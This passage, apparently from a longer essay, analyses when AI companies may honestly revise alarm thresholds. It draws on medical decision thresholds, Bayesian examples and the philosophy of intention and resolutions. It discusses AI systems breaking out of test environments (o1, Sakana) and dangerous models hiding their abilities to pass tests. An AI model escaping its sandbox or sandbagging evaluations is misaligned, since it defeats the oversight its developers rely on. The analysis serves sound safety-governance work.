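Doctors face this choice whenever they could treat a patient at once or order a test. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two thresholds for it. If the probability of disease is below the "testing threshold", the doctor withholds treatment. If it is above the "test-treatment threshold", the doctor treats without further testing. The test is worth doing only between the two. The thresholds depend on how reliable and risky the test is, and on the benefits and risks of the treatment. For example, if the company's perfect test costs 3, the company should do nothing below a probability of about 0.8%, test between 0.8% and 6.4%, and halt at once above that.

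When there is no test to consider, the medical rule is the same as the company's. If treatment causes harm H to a healthy patient and gives a sick one net benefit B, the doctor should treat when the probability of disease is at least H/(H + B). H corresponds to C, and B to eL − C. With H = 10 and B = 490, the threshold is again 2%.

If the delay is long or dangerous enough, halting at once is better than waiting for the test. At a probability of 3% and with a free test, this is true if the delay would reduce the avertable loss to below about 177, which could happen if a model were already spreading outside the company's computers. Halting now is also better if the test never gives a false alarm but misses more than about 57% of dangerous models, even if the delay does no more harm than in the original example.

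The argument for waiting is also easy to repeat. Suppose the test is late and each further delay reduces the loss the company can avert by another 100. Halting is now worth 0.03 × 400 − 10 = 2, but waiting one more round is worth 0.03 × 290 = 8.7, so the company waits. If the test is late again, waiting is worth 5.7, and after another delay it is worth 2.7. In both cases, halting without the test result is no longer worth its cost. Each decision was correct given what the company believed, but it wrongly believed four times in a row that the test was about to arrive. A company that defends a delay this way should therefore name the test and the date it expects the result, so that others can compare the date with its record.

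### A threshold that moved for stated reasons

In July 2014 NICE, which issues guidance to the health service in England, halved a threshold of this kind. Under the old guidance, preventive treatment with statins, which lower cholesterol, started at a 20% risk of developing cardiovascular disease within ten years. The new guidance lowered this to 10%. NICE's *Taking further steps to tackle the risk from heart attacks and strokes* (2014) quotes Mark Baker, a NICE director, on the reasons: "The effectiveness of these medicines is now well proven and their cost has fallen." In the formula's terms, C had fallen and the evidence for a worthwhile e had strengthened.

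Martin Duerden, a family doctor who helped to write the guideline, explained in Pulse's *Using statins to lower CV risk* that doctors would have to treat an estimated 50 patients with a 15% risk for five years to prevent one major vascular event or death. For patients with a 10% risk, they would have to treat 74. The average patient thus gains less at the lower risk, and treatment became worthwhile there largely because generic statins had become so cheap. Critics of the change objected to "mass medication", and some raised conflicts of interest in the guideline group. Duerden replied that the group had not recommended any branded drug still under patent. Critics could check both that claim and the price of statins.

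They could also see which part of the rule had changed. NICE stated its threshold as a probability and named the calculator that doctors should use to estimate a patient's risk, so nobody could mistake a lower threshold for a higher estimate of the danger. When the riverside council moved its line from four metres to five, it gave residents no similar way to tell whether it had changed its threshold or its estimate of the danger.

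NICE reviewed the guidance again in 2023 and found that statins were cost effective even below a 10% risk. The reasoning used in 2014 would have lowered the threshold again, but the committee kept it at 10%. NICE's *Rationale and impact* explains that only about half of the people at or above 10% were taking a drug to lower their cholesterol, and that the committee expected uptake to be even lower among people below 10%. The committee thought that reaching more of the people who stood to gain most would do more good than lowering the threshold. It still allowed doctors to prescribe a statin to anyone below 10% who wanted one.

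This reason is weaker than those of 2014. Doctors could lower the threshold and also try harder to reach high-risk patients, unless they lack the time for both. If they lack the time, the cost of each extra offer includes the better use they could have made of that time, and the committee's decision fits the formula. Critics can argue about this because the committee published its reason and the audit figures behind it.

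### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

NICE could state its threshold as a probability because doctors have calculators that estimate the risk of heart disease from long records of patients. AI companies have nothing comparable, and most state their triggers as capabilities. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) propose a way to connect capability triggers to probabilities of harm. They define a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a company or regulator will accept. For example, a company might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the probability that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage.

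In their procedure, the company first sets this limit, then builds risk models that trace how a capability could lead to harm. For example, a terrorist group might use an AI model's knowledge of biology to devise, build and release a weapon that kills a number of people. The company uses these risk models to work out how capable a system would have to be before the risk exceeded the limit, and which safeguards would bring the risk back down. That level of capability becomes the capability threshold, and the safeguards become the response.

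A risk model is a written evidential link, and the limit serves as an action threshold. If a company published both and later moved its capability threshold, outsiders could ask whether the model or the limit had changed.

Koessler and colleagues suggest that a company can take the expense of safeguards into account by accepting a higher limit, which is how C enters the formula. Many industries are stricter. They set a ceiling on risk that must not be exceeded, whatever the expense, and below it a zone in which operators must reduce the risk until doing more would cost grossly more than it achieved. For British nuclear plants, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. The formula alone would justify a ceiling only if L were so large that no realistic C could outweigh it. But a ceiling also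 stops a company that has exceeded it from pleading that safeguards have become more expensive, an excuse that companies have a strong motive to use.

Koessler and colleagues argue that, until risk estimates become more reliable, companies should rely mainly on capability thresholds and use risk thresholds to inform decisions but not settle them. They would even let a company keep a capability threshold that its own risk estimate cast doubt on, if the capability brought substantial benefits or the company had good reason to distrust the estimate. This is prudent while the estimates are poor, but it also makes it easy for a company to keep the threshold it prefers.

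In mid-2024 they observed that companies seemed to ask mostly whether a capability *could* cause large-scale harm, and seldom how likely that was. In February 2025 the Frontier Model Forum noted an alternative to capability thresholds, in which the developer starts from outcomes it will not tolerate and tests whether a model would uniquely enable someone to cause them. An outsider who reads either type of framework learns what a model must be able to do before the company responds, but usually not how likely the company thinks harm would then be, or how likely it would have to be for the company to respond.

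### What counts as a reason to move the line

The threshold C/(eL) contains three quantities, so anyone who moves it should be able to say which of them changed. The occurrence of the trigger is not enough, because an event such as an escape from a test environment is evidence about p, which is not in the formula. An incident can still teach people something about C, e or L. For example, a company that halts training for two weeks learns what a halt costs and may revise C up or down.

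The same requirement applies when circumstances favour caution. A company that raised its threshold when rivals sped up should lower it if the rivals agree to slow down, and it should lower the threshold for using a safeguard when the safeguard becomes cheaper. If it responds only to changes that let it carry on, it is using the formula selectively, even if each revision is justified on its own.

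Changes in C and e are also matters of fact. How bad it would be to lose a year's revenue is partly a judgement of value, but whether rivals would carry on during a halt is a factual question. If a company had no evidence that they would, and first made the claim in the week its own trigger was met because it would let the company continue, the claim would be ad hoc in much the same way as the parapsychologist's claim that sceptical observers had spoiled the experiment.

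The argument from rivals has a further weakness, because every company can use it. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies count their competitors' expected systems as part of the background risk, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Suppose a halt costs each company 10, the possible loss is 1,000, and every company puts the danger at 5%. If a halt averts a tenth of the loss when one company stops and half when all do, the threshold is 10% for a company acting alone and 2% for all of them together. Each is then right to carry on alone, although all should stop. But the companies can also try to arrange a joint halt, which would be worth 0.05 × 500 − 10 = 15 to each, so even a one-in-five chance of agreement is worth 3. If the attempt costs less than that, a company that cites its rivals as a reason to carry on should also be trying to reach an agreement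 with them.

A sceptic will say that C, L and e are guesses loose enough to justify any threshold. If C might be anywhere from 2 to 50, L from 1000 to 100,000 and e from 0.1 to 0.5, the threshold could be anything from 0.004% to 50%. Richardson concedes that even in weather forecasting, little is generally known about individual users' circumstances. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 AI specialists in autumn 2024. The specialists generally agreed that thresholds need a justification, but they did not agree on how to justify particular ones. They also warned that companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold.

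The sceptic is right about the level of a threshold, and nobody should defend 2% as a measured value. The objection is much weaker against a *change* in the threshold, because the quantities that stay the same cancel out. If a safeguard's cost falls to a fifth, the threshold for using it falls to a fifth, whether L is a thousand or a hundred thousand. If e falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the threshold rises fivefold. A company that cites this fall in e can defend raising its threshold from 2% to 10%, but not to 50%.

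This reply requires some record of what people believed before the incident. Someone who never mentioned costs or rivals until her trigger was met can choose the values that suit her, and nobody could tell from the formula alone. Her values are easier to check if she has used the same quantities elsewhere. For example, a company that tells legislators its technology could end in catastrophe has set L very high, so it cannot consistently use a small L when someone asks it to halt.

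Koessler and colleagues point out that deciding in advance how much risk is acceptable makes it harder for companies to talk themselves into accepting more, but gives them a motive to produce low estimates of the risk. A company that cannot raise its threshold from 2% to 10% may instead estimate the risk at 1% and so stay below the threshold. Koessler and colleagues' remedies include using outside assessors and having different people estimate separate steps on the path to harm, so that no assessor estimates the total.

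## The factual claim inside an alarm criterion

After a trigger occurs, a company that lowers its estimate of the danger usually does so by denying that the trigger is evidence of danger. Everyone who names a trigger assumes that it is, since an event equally common among safe and dangerous systems is no reason for alarm. This assumption is a factual claim, so anyone who drops it after the trigger has occurred can be charged with ad hocness. Dropping it also affects what that person can consistently believe about other systems.

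### A worked example

Suppose a researcher believes that one AI system in a hundred is dangerous. She expects half of the dangerous systems to break out of their test environments, but only 2% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 systems, 100 would be dangerous and 50 of those would break out, along with 198 of the 9,900 safe ones. A system that has broken out is therefore dangerous with probability 50/248, or about 20%.

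When a system does break out, the researcher investigates and concludes that safe systems do this 40% of the time, because testers often leave openings and any competent program will use them. In that case, 3,960 safe systems would break out along with the 50 dangerous ones, and the probability of danger is 50/4,010, or about 1.2%. If her action threshold is 2%, she no longer has to act, though she would have had to under the old figure.

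She may be right, because people do underestimate false alarms. But she changed her claim about safe systems just when the old one would have required her to act. If her only evidence for the new rate is the break-out she wants to discount, the change is ad hoc on most philosophical accounts. She needs other evidence, such as break-outs by systems she has separate reasons to think are safe.

The new rate, which leads her to discount the alarm, also weakens the reassurance she used to take when a system stayed inside its test environment, as most do. Under her original figures, 9,752 of the 10,000 systems stay inside and 50 of those are dangerous, so the probability of danger is about 0.5%, half of what it was before the test. Under the revised figures, only 5,990 stay inside and 50 of those are still dangerous, so the probability is about 0.8%.

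This can affect systems that she has already approved. Suppose a safeguard is worth using whenever the probability of danger exceeds 0.7%. On the old figures, she was right to leave it off every system that stayed within the limit, but the new figures mean she should go back and add it to all of them. If she cites the 40% rate to excuse one system and does nothing about the others, she is applying the new rate to the bad result and the old rate to the good ones.

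The figures are invented, but the same constraint applies to any figures. Her probability of danger before a test must equal the average of her probabilities after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. So if a break-out would not change her probability, the lack of one cannot change it either.

The new rate must also be consistent with earlier test results. Suppose ten safe systems took the same test earlier and none broke out. The chance of that was about 82% if the false-alarm rate is 2%, but only about 0.6% if it is 40%. The researcher can reply that the earlier systems were not capable enough to use the openings, and may well be right. But then dangerous systems of that generation could not have broken out either, so staying inside was not evidence that a system was safe.

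She could reach 1.2% in other ways. She could say that a dangerous system would hide its abilities and break out only 2.5% of the time. She would then lose nearly all the reassurance, because a system that stayed inside would still have just under a 1% chance of being dangerous. Or she could keep both rates and say that only one system in 2,000 was ever dangerous. She would lose no reassurance, so the symmetry requirement does not rule this out, but she would have to explain why she thought the danger twenty times as likely the week before.

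An alarm going off can also be legitimate evidence that it is unreliable. Suppose the researcher had thought from the start that there was a 10% chance that the false-alarm rate was 40% rather than 2%. A break-out is much more likely if the rate is 40%, so seeing one should raise her confidence in the higher rate from 10% to 64%, and should raise her probability of danger only to 8%. Someone who already had such doubts can discount an alarm without contradicting herself. But if she had voiced those doubts when she stated the criterion, she would have told people that a break-out meant an 8% chance of danger, not 20%.

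### Explanations and excuses

People who discount an alarm usually explain how it was triggered and seldom quote rates. Alexander, for example, pointed out that o1's testers had asked it to hack and had not put their own systems off limits. Such an explanation is informative if it would be true more often of safe systems than of dangerous ones.

Suppose that 90% of break-outs by safe systems follow an instruction to hack, compared with 45% of break-outs by dangerous systems. Learning that a break-out followed such an instruction halves the odds that the system is dangerous, so the probability falls from 20% to about 11%. An explanation would lower it to 1.2% only if it were twenty times as common among safe systems' break-outs as among dangerous systems'. A hole in the sandbox is unlikely to meet that standard, because a dangerous system would presumably use the same hole.

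If an instruction to break out makes a break-out less alarming, then a break-out without an instruction must be more alarming. Under the same figures, a system that breaks out without being asked has about a 58% probability of being dangerous. Anyone who offers the instruction as an explanation must therefore be more alarmed by a future break-out that lacks one. An explanation is an excuse if it could be given whatever happened. "It was only doing what it was trained to do" is as true of a dangerous language model as of a safe one, so it should not change the probability that the model is dangerous.

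Alexander's worry that nothing will seem scary once a real AI has done it suggests a more general objection. Even a dangerous system works by some mechanism, and an engineer who traces the steps will usually find that each one looks dull. Koppel's explanation of the Sakana case, that the program was only clearing an error, is good evidence that it was not seeking power. But the explanation does little to rule out a different danger, because the same mechanism could remove any other limit that produced an error message, including one that protected people.

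This objection would be too strong if it ruled out every reassuring explanation. If the riverside town's engineer finds that a branch was jamming the gauge, the residents can go back to bed. The jammed gauge implies that the river is lower than the reading, which someone can check by clearing the branch. The explanation of o1's behaviour implies that a capable system will use any opening it finds that helps with its task. This explanation makes revolt less likely, but it also implies more break-outs as systems get better at finding openings.

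### Were the early milestones poor proxies?

Some people who deny an evidential link argue more broadly that the people who chose the trigger misunderstood what it would take to meet it. *Summits and Goalposts*, a 2026 essay on AI progress, calls such a trigger a "false summit", a point that looks like the top of the mountain only from below. In the essay's example, a student who had made friends online through text alone realised, when AI companions became possible, that she and her friends had always assumed they would meet if one of them travelled near the other. Nobody had listed this as a condition of friendship because there had been no need to before.

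We have good reason to expect false summits, because people infer other abilities from one ability based on their experience of other people, in whom abilities tend to go together. In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe described a program of about 960 lines that beat the average human score on some IQ tests. It recognised a few standard types of question and could do nothing else. A person with that score could probably learn a job, but the program could not.

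*Summits and Goalposts* uses Lakatos's distinction between research programmes that respond to trouble with new predictions and those that merely absorb it to separate false summits from moved goalposts. Its favourable example is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests based on François Chollet's account of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. After OpenAI's o3 model scored about 80% on the first version in late 2024, the designers issued harder versions, each aimed at abilities they had named. Leading models approached human level on the second version within about a year. The third tests exploration, goal-setting and planning. Each time, the designers committed themselves to a test that a machine could do well on, while someone who only says "that isn't real intelligence" has made no such commitment.

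Lakatos's distinction is less useful for alarm criteria. A commentator could replace each trigger with a harder and more informative one, make honest predictions every time, and still never act. The symmetry requirement helps here. If passing a common-sense test shows little about a machine's understanding, a sceptic who cited earlier failures as proof that machines understood nothing should withdraw some of that argument too.

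Nearly all the discarded proxies turned out to be too easy, but this is weaker evidence of bias than it seems. Unbiased choices should have included some proxies that were too hard, so that the danger arrived before the trigger. But people may not notice a hard proxy until someone is hurt, whereas they notice an easy one as soon as a system meets it. Some of the triggers still in use may therefore be too hard, which makes the one-sided record a worse sign for safety than it seems.

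### The evidence from biology

Many safety frameworks at AI companies treat a model as dangerous if it could help a person with little training make a biological weapon. Nobody can test this directly, so companies use substitutes, such as planning exercises and questions about laboratory work. They then need to know how well these substitutes predict what a person could do in a laboratory, and they have tested this at some length.

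Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a trial in which participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed averaged 63%, 2.53 times the 25% average of those who had only the internet. Anthropic's threshold for stricter safeguards was 2.8 times, or a score of 70%, which is within the company's margin of 13 points above or below 63%. All the participants made critical errors. On two long virology exercises, however, later Claude models scored 0.89 and 0.91, above a threshold of 0.8.

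Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards to Opus 4 as a precaution. In a post about its safety framework, Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models pass most of the quick biology tests. Anthropic can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the results are not enough to argue strongly that it is high.

One can discount a pass without being evasive, and keep most of the reassurance from earlier failures, if nearly all dangerous models would pass the test and many safe ones would too. Nearly all dangerous models would pass because a model that cannot answer the questions is unlikely to be able to teach the subject. Suppose, with the same 1% prior, that 98% of dangerous models and 40% of safe ones pass. The probability that a model is dangerous then falls to about 0.03% if it fails, which nearly rules the danger out, and rises only to about 2.4%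 if it passes. A company with an action threshold of 2% should still act on a pass.

Anthropic also wrote that it had supported "an extensive wet-lab trial" (one in which people handle real biological materials) and that the results remained ambiguous. It did not name the trial, but this was almost certainly the one reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), published six days before the post. In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), Anthropic had said it was co-sponsoring a laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum with the non-profit Sentinel Bio. Hong and colleagues list both organisations among their funders and thank four Anthropic employees for help with the design.

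Researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. The materials were harmless substitutes. All participants could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 without their safety filters. The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI managed this (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

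The difference is far too small to show that AI hurt. It is also weak evidence that AI did not help, because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. They calculate that a trial of this size had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of success and a 36% chance of detecting a doubling. If AI made no difference, the chance of finding no significant benefit was at least 95%. Finding no significant benefit should therefore make a tripling less likely relative to no effect by a factor of about 3.5, but a doubling by a factor of only about 1.5.

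Other results point to a modest benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and a later analysis that pooled all five estimated that AI improved performance on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The tasks left out much of what a real attempt would require, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. But the participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work.

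Hong and colleagues also changed a criterion after the laboratory work had ended. They lowered the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure, which participants had received too little material to reach. They did this before they knew who belonged to which group, so they could not have chosen the new figure to favour one result. A similar change to an AI company's framework would look like changing the standard to suit the result. Companies can seldom revise a trigger blind, as the researchers did, because they usually know which model has met it.

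Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report a survey of 77 forecasters and specialists who had expected AI to help people in a lab trial much more than it did. Before the results came out, they estimated the probability of a very large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028. Of the 65 who answered again afterwards, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also said what their estimates would be if 25% of the AI group and 5% of the others succeeded in a future trial, and the median rose to 0.7%. Forecasters who say what result would worry them have a much better claim to be reassured when AI helps less than they expected.

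The trial's result becomes less reassuring as new models appear, though. Luca Righetti, one of its senior authors, notes in a post for METR (2026) that four new frontier models came out while it was running, and he proposes a new trial about every six months. If the trial had found that mid-2025 AI helped novices a great deal, that finding would probably have applied to later models too, because models tend to improve. For the same reason, a finding that it did not help much may not apply to later models, so people can reasonably treat the two results differently when judging those models.

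The reason AI helped so little also matters. If novices failed because laboratory work needs skilled hands, better advice from a model might not change much. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' transcripts and found that the models had frequently given wrong advice. The article's main example contrasts a mid-2025 model that recommends the wrong DNA fragments with a 2026 model that recommends the right ones. To the extent that bad advice was the obstacle, the trial is less reassuring about newer models. This explanation weakens a reassurance, just as the explanation of o1's break-out weakened an alarm, and anyone who accepts such reasoning in one case should accept it in the other.

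No one appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that AI may help people much more with digital analysis than with physical work. It cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as those with only the internet. Automation may narrow the gap between AI's help with digital and physical work. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues found that every AI agent they tested beat the median expert on three tasks, including writing code for laboratory robots. In three experiments, robots running one model's code assembled DNA correctly.

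Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small planning trial that compared Beam with another model, Kimi K3. The result was not statistically significant, and one participant's score was far from the rest. The company nevertheless concluded that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". A sample too small to tell two models apart is also a poor basis for saying that neither helps. A company should not rely on a comforting result from so few people if it would dismiss an alarming one. Reflection says that its laboratory trials are at an early stage.

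### Finding out which part moved

To judge whether a revision is ad hoc, a critic has to find out which part of the criterion has changed. She can begin by asking whether the event would have met the trigger as people understood it beforehand. If it would have, and the speaker now defines the trigger more narrowly, he has changed the trigger and should say which past incidents the new definition excludes and why.

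If they agree on the trigger, she can ask how likely the speaker would originally have thought danger was after such an event, and how likely he thinks it is now. If the figure has fallen, he has changed either the evidential link or his prior. He must then give her evidence for the change, and if he now thinks false alarms are more common, he must also withdraw part of his earlier reassurance. If the figure is unchanged, she can ask whether he would act if acting had the drawbacks and benefits he originally expected. If he would, he has changed his action threshold, and he should name the drawback or option that changed. If he agrees that action is due but offers something milder than he promised, he has changed the response, and he has to show how much of the loss the milder measure would prevent.

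A company can revise both its estimate of the danger and its threshold for action at once. Suppose it would once have put the danger after a break-out at 20% and had an action threshold of 10%. It now says that an instruction to hack reduces the danger to 11%, and that higher costs raise the threshold to 12%. Neither change alone would excuse it from acting, since 11% is above the old threshold and 20% is above the new one. A critic therefore has to refute only one of the changes to show that the company should act.

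In practice people rarely say which part has changed, and many have never separated the parts. Their next actions give some indication. A company that has only become more worried about the cost of halting should still want cheap safeguards, and should use them on every system that poses the same danger. If it rejects those too, it probably now thinks the danger is smaller, and critics can ask for its evidence. This inference can fail, because a company may add safeguards to please customers or reject them because they annoy users.

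## When a settled decision may be reopened

A company may give an honest reason for changing its criterion and still be reconsidering it at the wrong time. A company states a rule in advance to settle what it will do when the trigger occurs. If it works out its threshold afresh on that day, it might as well have had no rule. But if it may never revisit the question, it will sometimes do harm only because it is keeping to an earlier decision. Philosophers of action use the term "reconsideration" for reopening a question that an earlier decision had settled, and they disagree about when it is rational.

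Three cases illustrate the disagreement. On Monday, a woman resolves to have no more than two drinks at Friday's party. After her second, the host opens a very good bottle, and she thinks a third glass would do no harm. A patient and his doctor agree on a six-month course of a drug, but after two months a blood test shows that it is damaging his liver. In January, the safety committee of an AI company resolves that if a model breaks out of its test environment, the company will delay the release for three months while outsiders investigate. In June, a model breaks out the night before its release. The company has paid for the advertising, a rival is about to release a similar model, and a committee member proposes that they reconsider the January decision.

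Most people would say the patient should reopen his decision and the drinker should not. The committee has something in common with each of them.

### Why plans resist reconsideration

The philosopher Donald Davidson compared an intention to an "interim report" on what seems best given what one now knows. On that view, any relevant news is a reason to reconsider. Michael Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), replied that this overlooks what intentions are for. People have little time to think and need to coordinate with each other and with their own later activities. Someone who has decided to fly home on Sunday can arrange to be met at the airport and turn down an appointment that would make him miss the flight. He could do neither if he reconsidered the flight whenever he learned something new.

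In Bratman's example, a man who has decided to see a play arrives at the theatre and finds that the tickets cost more than he expected. Reconsidering is worthwhile only if it would both change his mind and bring a gain that outweighs the trouble, including any damage to other plans he has built around this one. It can therefore be reasonable for him to see the play even if he would have chosen a concert after reconsidering.

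Since asking these questions also takes time, people mostly rely on habits about when to reconsider. Bratman judges these habits by how well they serve a person's aims in the long run. If a good habit leads someone not to reconsider a plan, then it was reasonable not to reconsider it and reasonable to act on it. Such habits also make people reliable. A friend will go out of her way to have lunch with someone who keeps appointments, and an author can put up with the early work on a book if she knows she won't abandon the book at the first excuse.

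Bratman then faced an objection that J. J. C. Smart had raised against a similar theory in ethics. Suppose that keeping promises usually does good, but that in one unusual case breaking a promise would clearly do more good. Smart called it "superstitious rule-worship" to keep the promise anyway, if good consequences were the only reason for having the rule. Bratman answered by limiting his defence of habits. If it is obvious to a person that reconsidering would be worthwhile, she has to reconsider, unless she has a special reason to distrust her judgement.

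The patient clearly has to reconsider. If the blood test had shown only that another drug would work slightly faster, he could reasonably have carried on. The drinker may find it just as obvious that a third glass is a good idea, but she has a special reason to distrust that judgement because she has already had two.

The argument about saving time is weak in the committee's case, because a two-hour meeting is trivial compared with a three-month delay or a catastrophe. The argument from coordination is stronger if the outside investigators have set aside time. But the answer depends mostly on whether the members should distrust their own judgement on the night before a release, an exception that Bratman's paper hardly develops.

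### When temptation changes the judgement

In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (2003), Richard Holton defines a resolution as an intention that a person forms partly to defeat contrary inclinations she expects to have later. Weakness of will, on his account, is unreasonably revising a resolution because of those inclinations. A man who keeps vowing to give up meat and keeps giving in is weak-willed, while one who thinks he should give it up but has never intended to is merely inconsistent.

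Resolutions are necessary because temptation can affect judgement as well as desire. Liberman's *Reconsidering Resolutions* quotes Holton's view that temptation often works "by corrupting one's judgement". By the time the drinker reaches for the third glass, she may sincerely believe that drinking it is best, so telling her to do what she thinks best won't help. Holton adds, in an abstract of his paper "Rational Resolve" in his annotated *Bibliography*, that such changes of belief are not necessarily irrational. The committee's members may likewise have honestly come to believe by June that a break-out shows very little.

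Holton's remedy is to leave the question closed. He distinguishes reconsidering a resolution, which suspends it so that it no longer restrains anyone, from rehearsing it, which means reminding oneself of it and perhaps of the reasons for it. He cites Walter Mischel's experiments, in which children could have one cookie at once or two if they waited for an adult to come in. Children who could see either the one cookie or the two were far worse at waiting. Many of those who lasted sang, covered their eyes or told themselves quietly that they were waiting for two. The committee is rehearsing its decision if it reads out its January minutes in June, but reconsidering it if it debates a motion to amend it hours before the release.

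He does not recommend sticking to a resolution whatever happens. If someone resolves to go two days without water, just to see what it feels like, and finds after a day that the thirst is far worse than she had imagined, it would be merely stubborn of her to continue.

Holton's remedy for temptation pairs an intention to act with a second intention not to reconsider the first. Liberman objects that this may fail because temptation can weaken the second intention as easily as the first. If a committee resolves in January to ignore commercial pressure, and also resolves not to reopen that decision, the same people can later abandon both resolutions under that pressure. The objection is about whether resolutions work, and it does not settle whether the drinker ought to keep hers.

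On Holton's account, critics of revised alarm criteria can charge a company with weakness of will if it drops its criterion because the release is too valuable to delay. This complaint has nothing to do with ad hoc hypotheses, since the company may have made no false or unsupported claim about the danger.

### What an intention alone requires

John Broome asks much less of people who change their minds. In *Rationality*, he says that being rational is a matter of having a coherent mind. For example, a person should not intend to visit Venice, believe that she won't get there without a ticket, and have no intention of buying one. Another requirement, which he calls Persistence of Intention, is that an intention should continue over time unless something cancels it, such as reconsidering and changing one's mind. Miranda del Corral quotes his description of this as "just the requirement not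 to forget an intention" and objects that nobody can be rationally required not to forget. In the earlier *Are Intentions Reasons?* (2001), Broome held that a person may repudiate an intention without any reason.

By this standard, the drinker is not irrational if she thinks about the third glass and decides to have it. The patient may change his treatment, and the committee may vote to rescind its January rule, but it may not release the model without anyone mentioning the rule. The standard is weak, but some alarm criteria have been abandoned without meeting it. The Turing test, for example, seems to have lapsed without anybody deciding that it should. Del Corral's objection matters less for committees than for individuals, because committees keep minutes.

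Broome (2005) has a good argument against asking for more. In *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, he says that a person cannot give herself a reason to pursue something merely by adopting it as an aim, since the aim may be "pointless, stupid or harmful". Bratman had called creating a reason in this way bootstrapping. If the committee had resolved to halt whenever a model wrote a sonnet, that resolution would give it no reason to halt when one did.

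This seems to conflict with the Venice example, where intending the trip appears to give the traveller a reason to buy a ticket. Broome's solution is to apply the requirement to the whole conditional, "buy the ticket if you intend to go", so the traveller can satisfy it by buying the ticket or by giving up the trip. It does not follow that she has a reason to do each. Someone who should avoid being hungry this afternoon could eat the lunch on the table or kill himself, but he has no reason to kill himself.

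The committee is in the traveller's position. It intends to halt if a model breaks out, and a model has broken out, so it must either halt or drop the rule, and either would be consistent. A critic who accuses the company only of inconsistency therefore has no complaint once the company formally withdraws the rule. She needs some other ground for saying that it should have halted, such as the danger or the reasons it had for adopting a rule.

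Holton also faces the problem of bootstrapping. He imagines a young smoker who has good reason to give up soon, though no single cigarette will do her much harm. If she has resolved to stop today, she should refuse this morning's cigarette, but if she has resolved to stop next week, she may as well smoke it. Her resolution seems to have created a reason to refuse. Holton replies that it gives her a reason not to reconsider, and that if she does reconsider, the resolution is only one consideration among many. He compares her to people ruled by a perverse god who punishes every correct long division. It would be irrational for them to train themselves to get the answers wrong, but not to avoid doing long division.

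### Reasons that a rule excludes

In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz explained how a rule can affect a decision without being one more consideration to weigh. He introduced exclusionary reasons, which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. In his example, a friend tells Ann late one evening about a complicated investment that she must accept or refuse by midnight. She has not concluded that the investment is bad, but she refuses it because she is too tired after a long day to trust her judgment. The possible profit is a good reason to invest, and her tiredness is a reason not to act on it that night.

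An exclusionary reason rules out acting on other reasons because of their kind, however strong they seem. If Ann could set her tiredness aside whenever the profit looked large enough, she would have to assess the profit, which she is too tired to do. She may still think about the investment as long as she does not act on her conclusions. Raz is more lenient than Holton, who thinks a tempted person does better not to start thinking about the matter.

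A rule can exclude some reasons for reopening a decision and allow others. The drinker's resolution excludes the quality of the wine. The patient's plan might exclude his low spirits on a bad morning, but he and his doctor would hardly have meant it to exclude a blood test. The committee's rule presumably excludes the cost of delaying a release, since if that cost could override the rule, the rule would seldom delay anything.

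Raz agrees with Broome and Bratman that adopting an aim gives no reason to pursue it, so an exclusion needs further support. In Ann's case, that support is her tiredness. The committee must be able to point to something similar, such as a tendency to think badly about safety just before a release. If its members judge as well in June as they did in January, it is hard to see why they should ignore what they know in June.

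### If only the present counts

Brian Hedden denies that an earlier decision has any authority of its own. On his view, which he calls time-slice rationality, the rational choice for a person now depends only on her present state of mind, including her beliefs and desires. Her beliefs about what she decided last week matter in the same way as her beliefs about what other people decided.

There is a strong case for this. Suppose two drinkers at the party have the same beliefs and desires and have drunk the same amount of wine. One made a resolution on Monday and has completely forgotten it, and the other never made one. It would be strange to call only the first irrational for taking a third glass. Broome himself says that two minds alike in every other respect are equally rational, and Hedden in effect applies this to a mind at a single moment.

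It is also unclear why the earlier judgement should win. In January the committee knew nothing about this model or this break-out, so June seems the better time to decide. One could reply that the members were calmer in January, but that is a claim about their reliability, which they can assess in June like any other evidence. Hedden can treat the other advantages of keeping plans the same way, since the time it takes to rethink, the arrangements other people have made and the committee's reputation are also facts the members know about in June.

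On Hedden's view, the committee may even have to ignore an argument it finds convincing. In the earlier example, a halt costs 10, the possible loss is 1,000 and the danger is 5%, so a halt that averts half the loss is worth 15. Suppose someone now argues that the rival will release an equally dangerous model next week whatever happens, so halting would avert only a tenth of the loss. If so, halting is worth 0.05 × 100 − 10 = −5, and the company should carry on.

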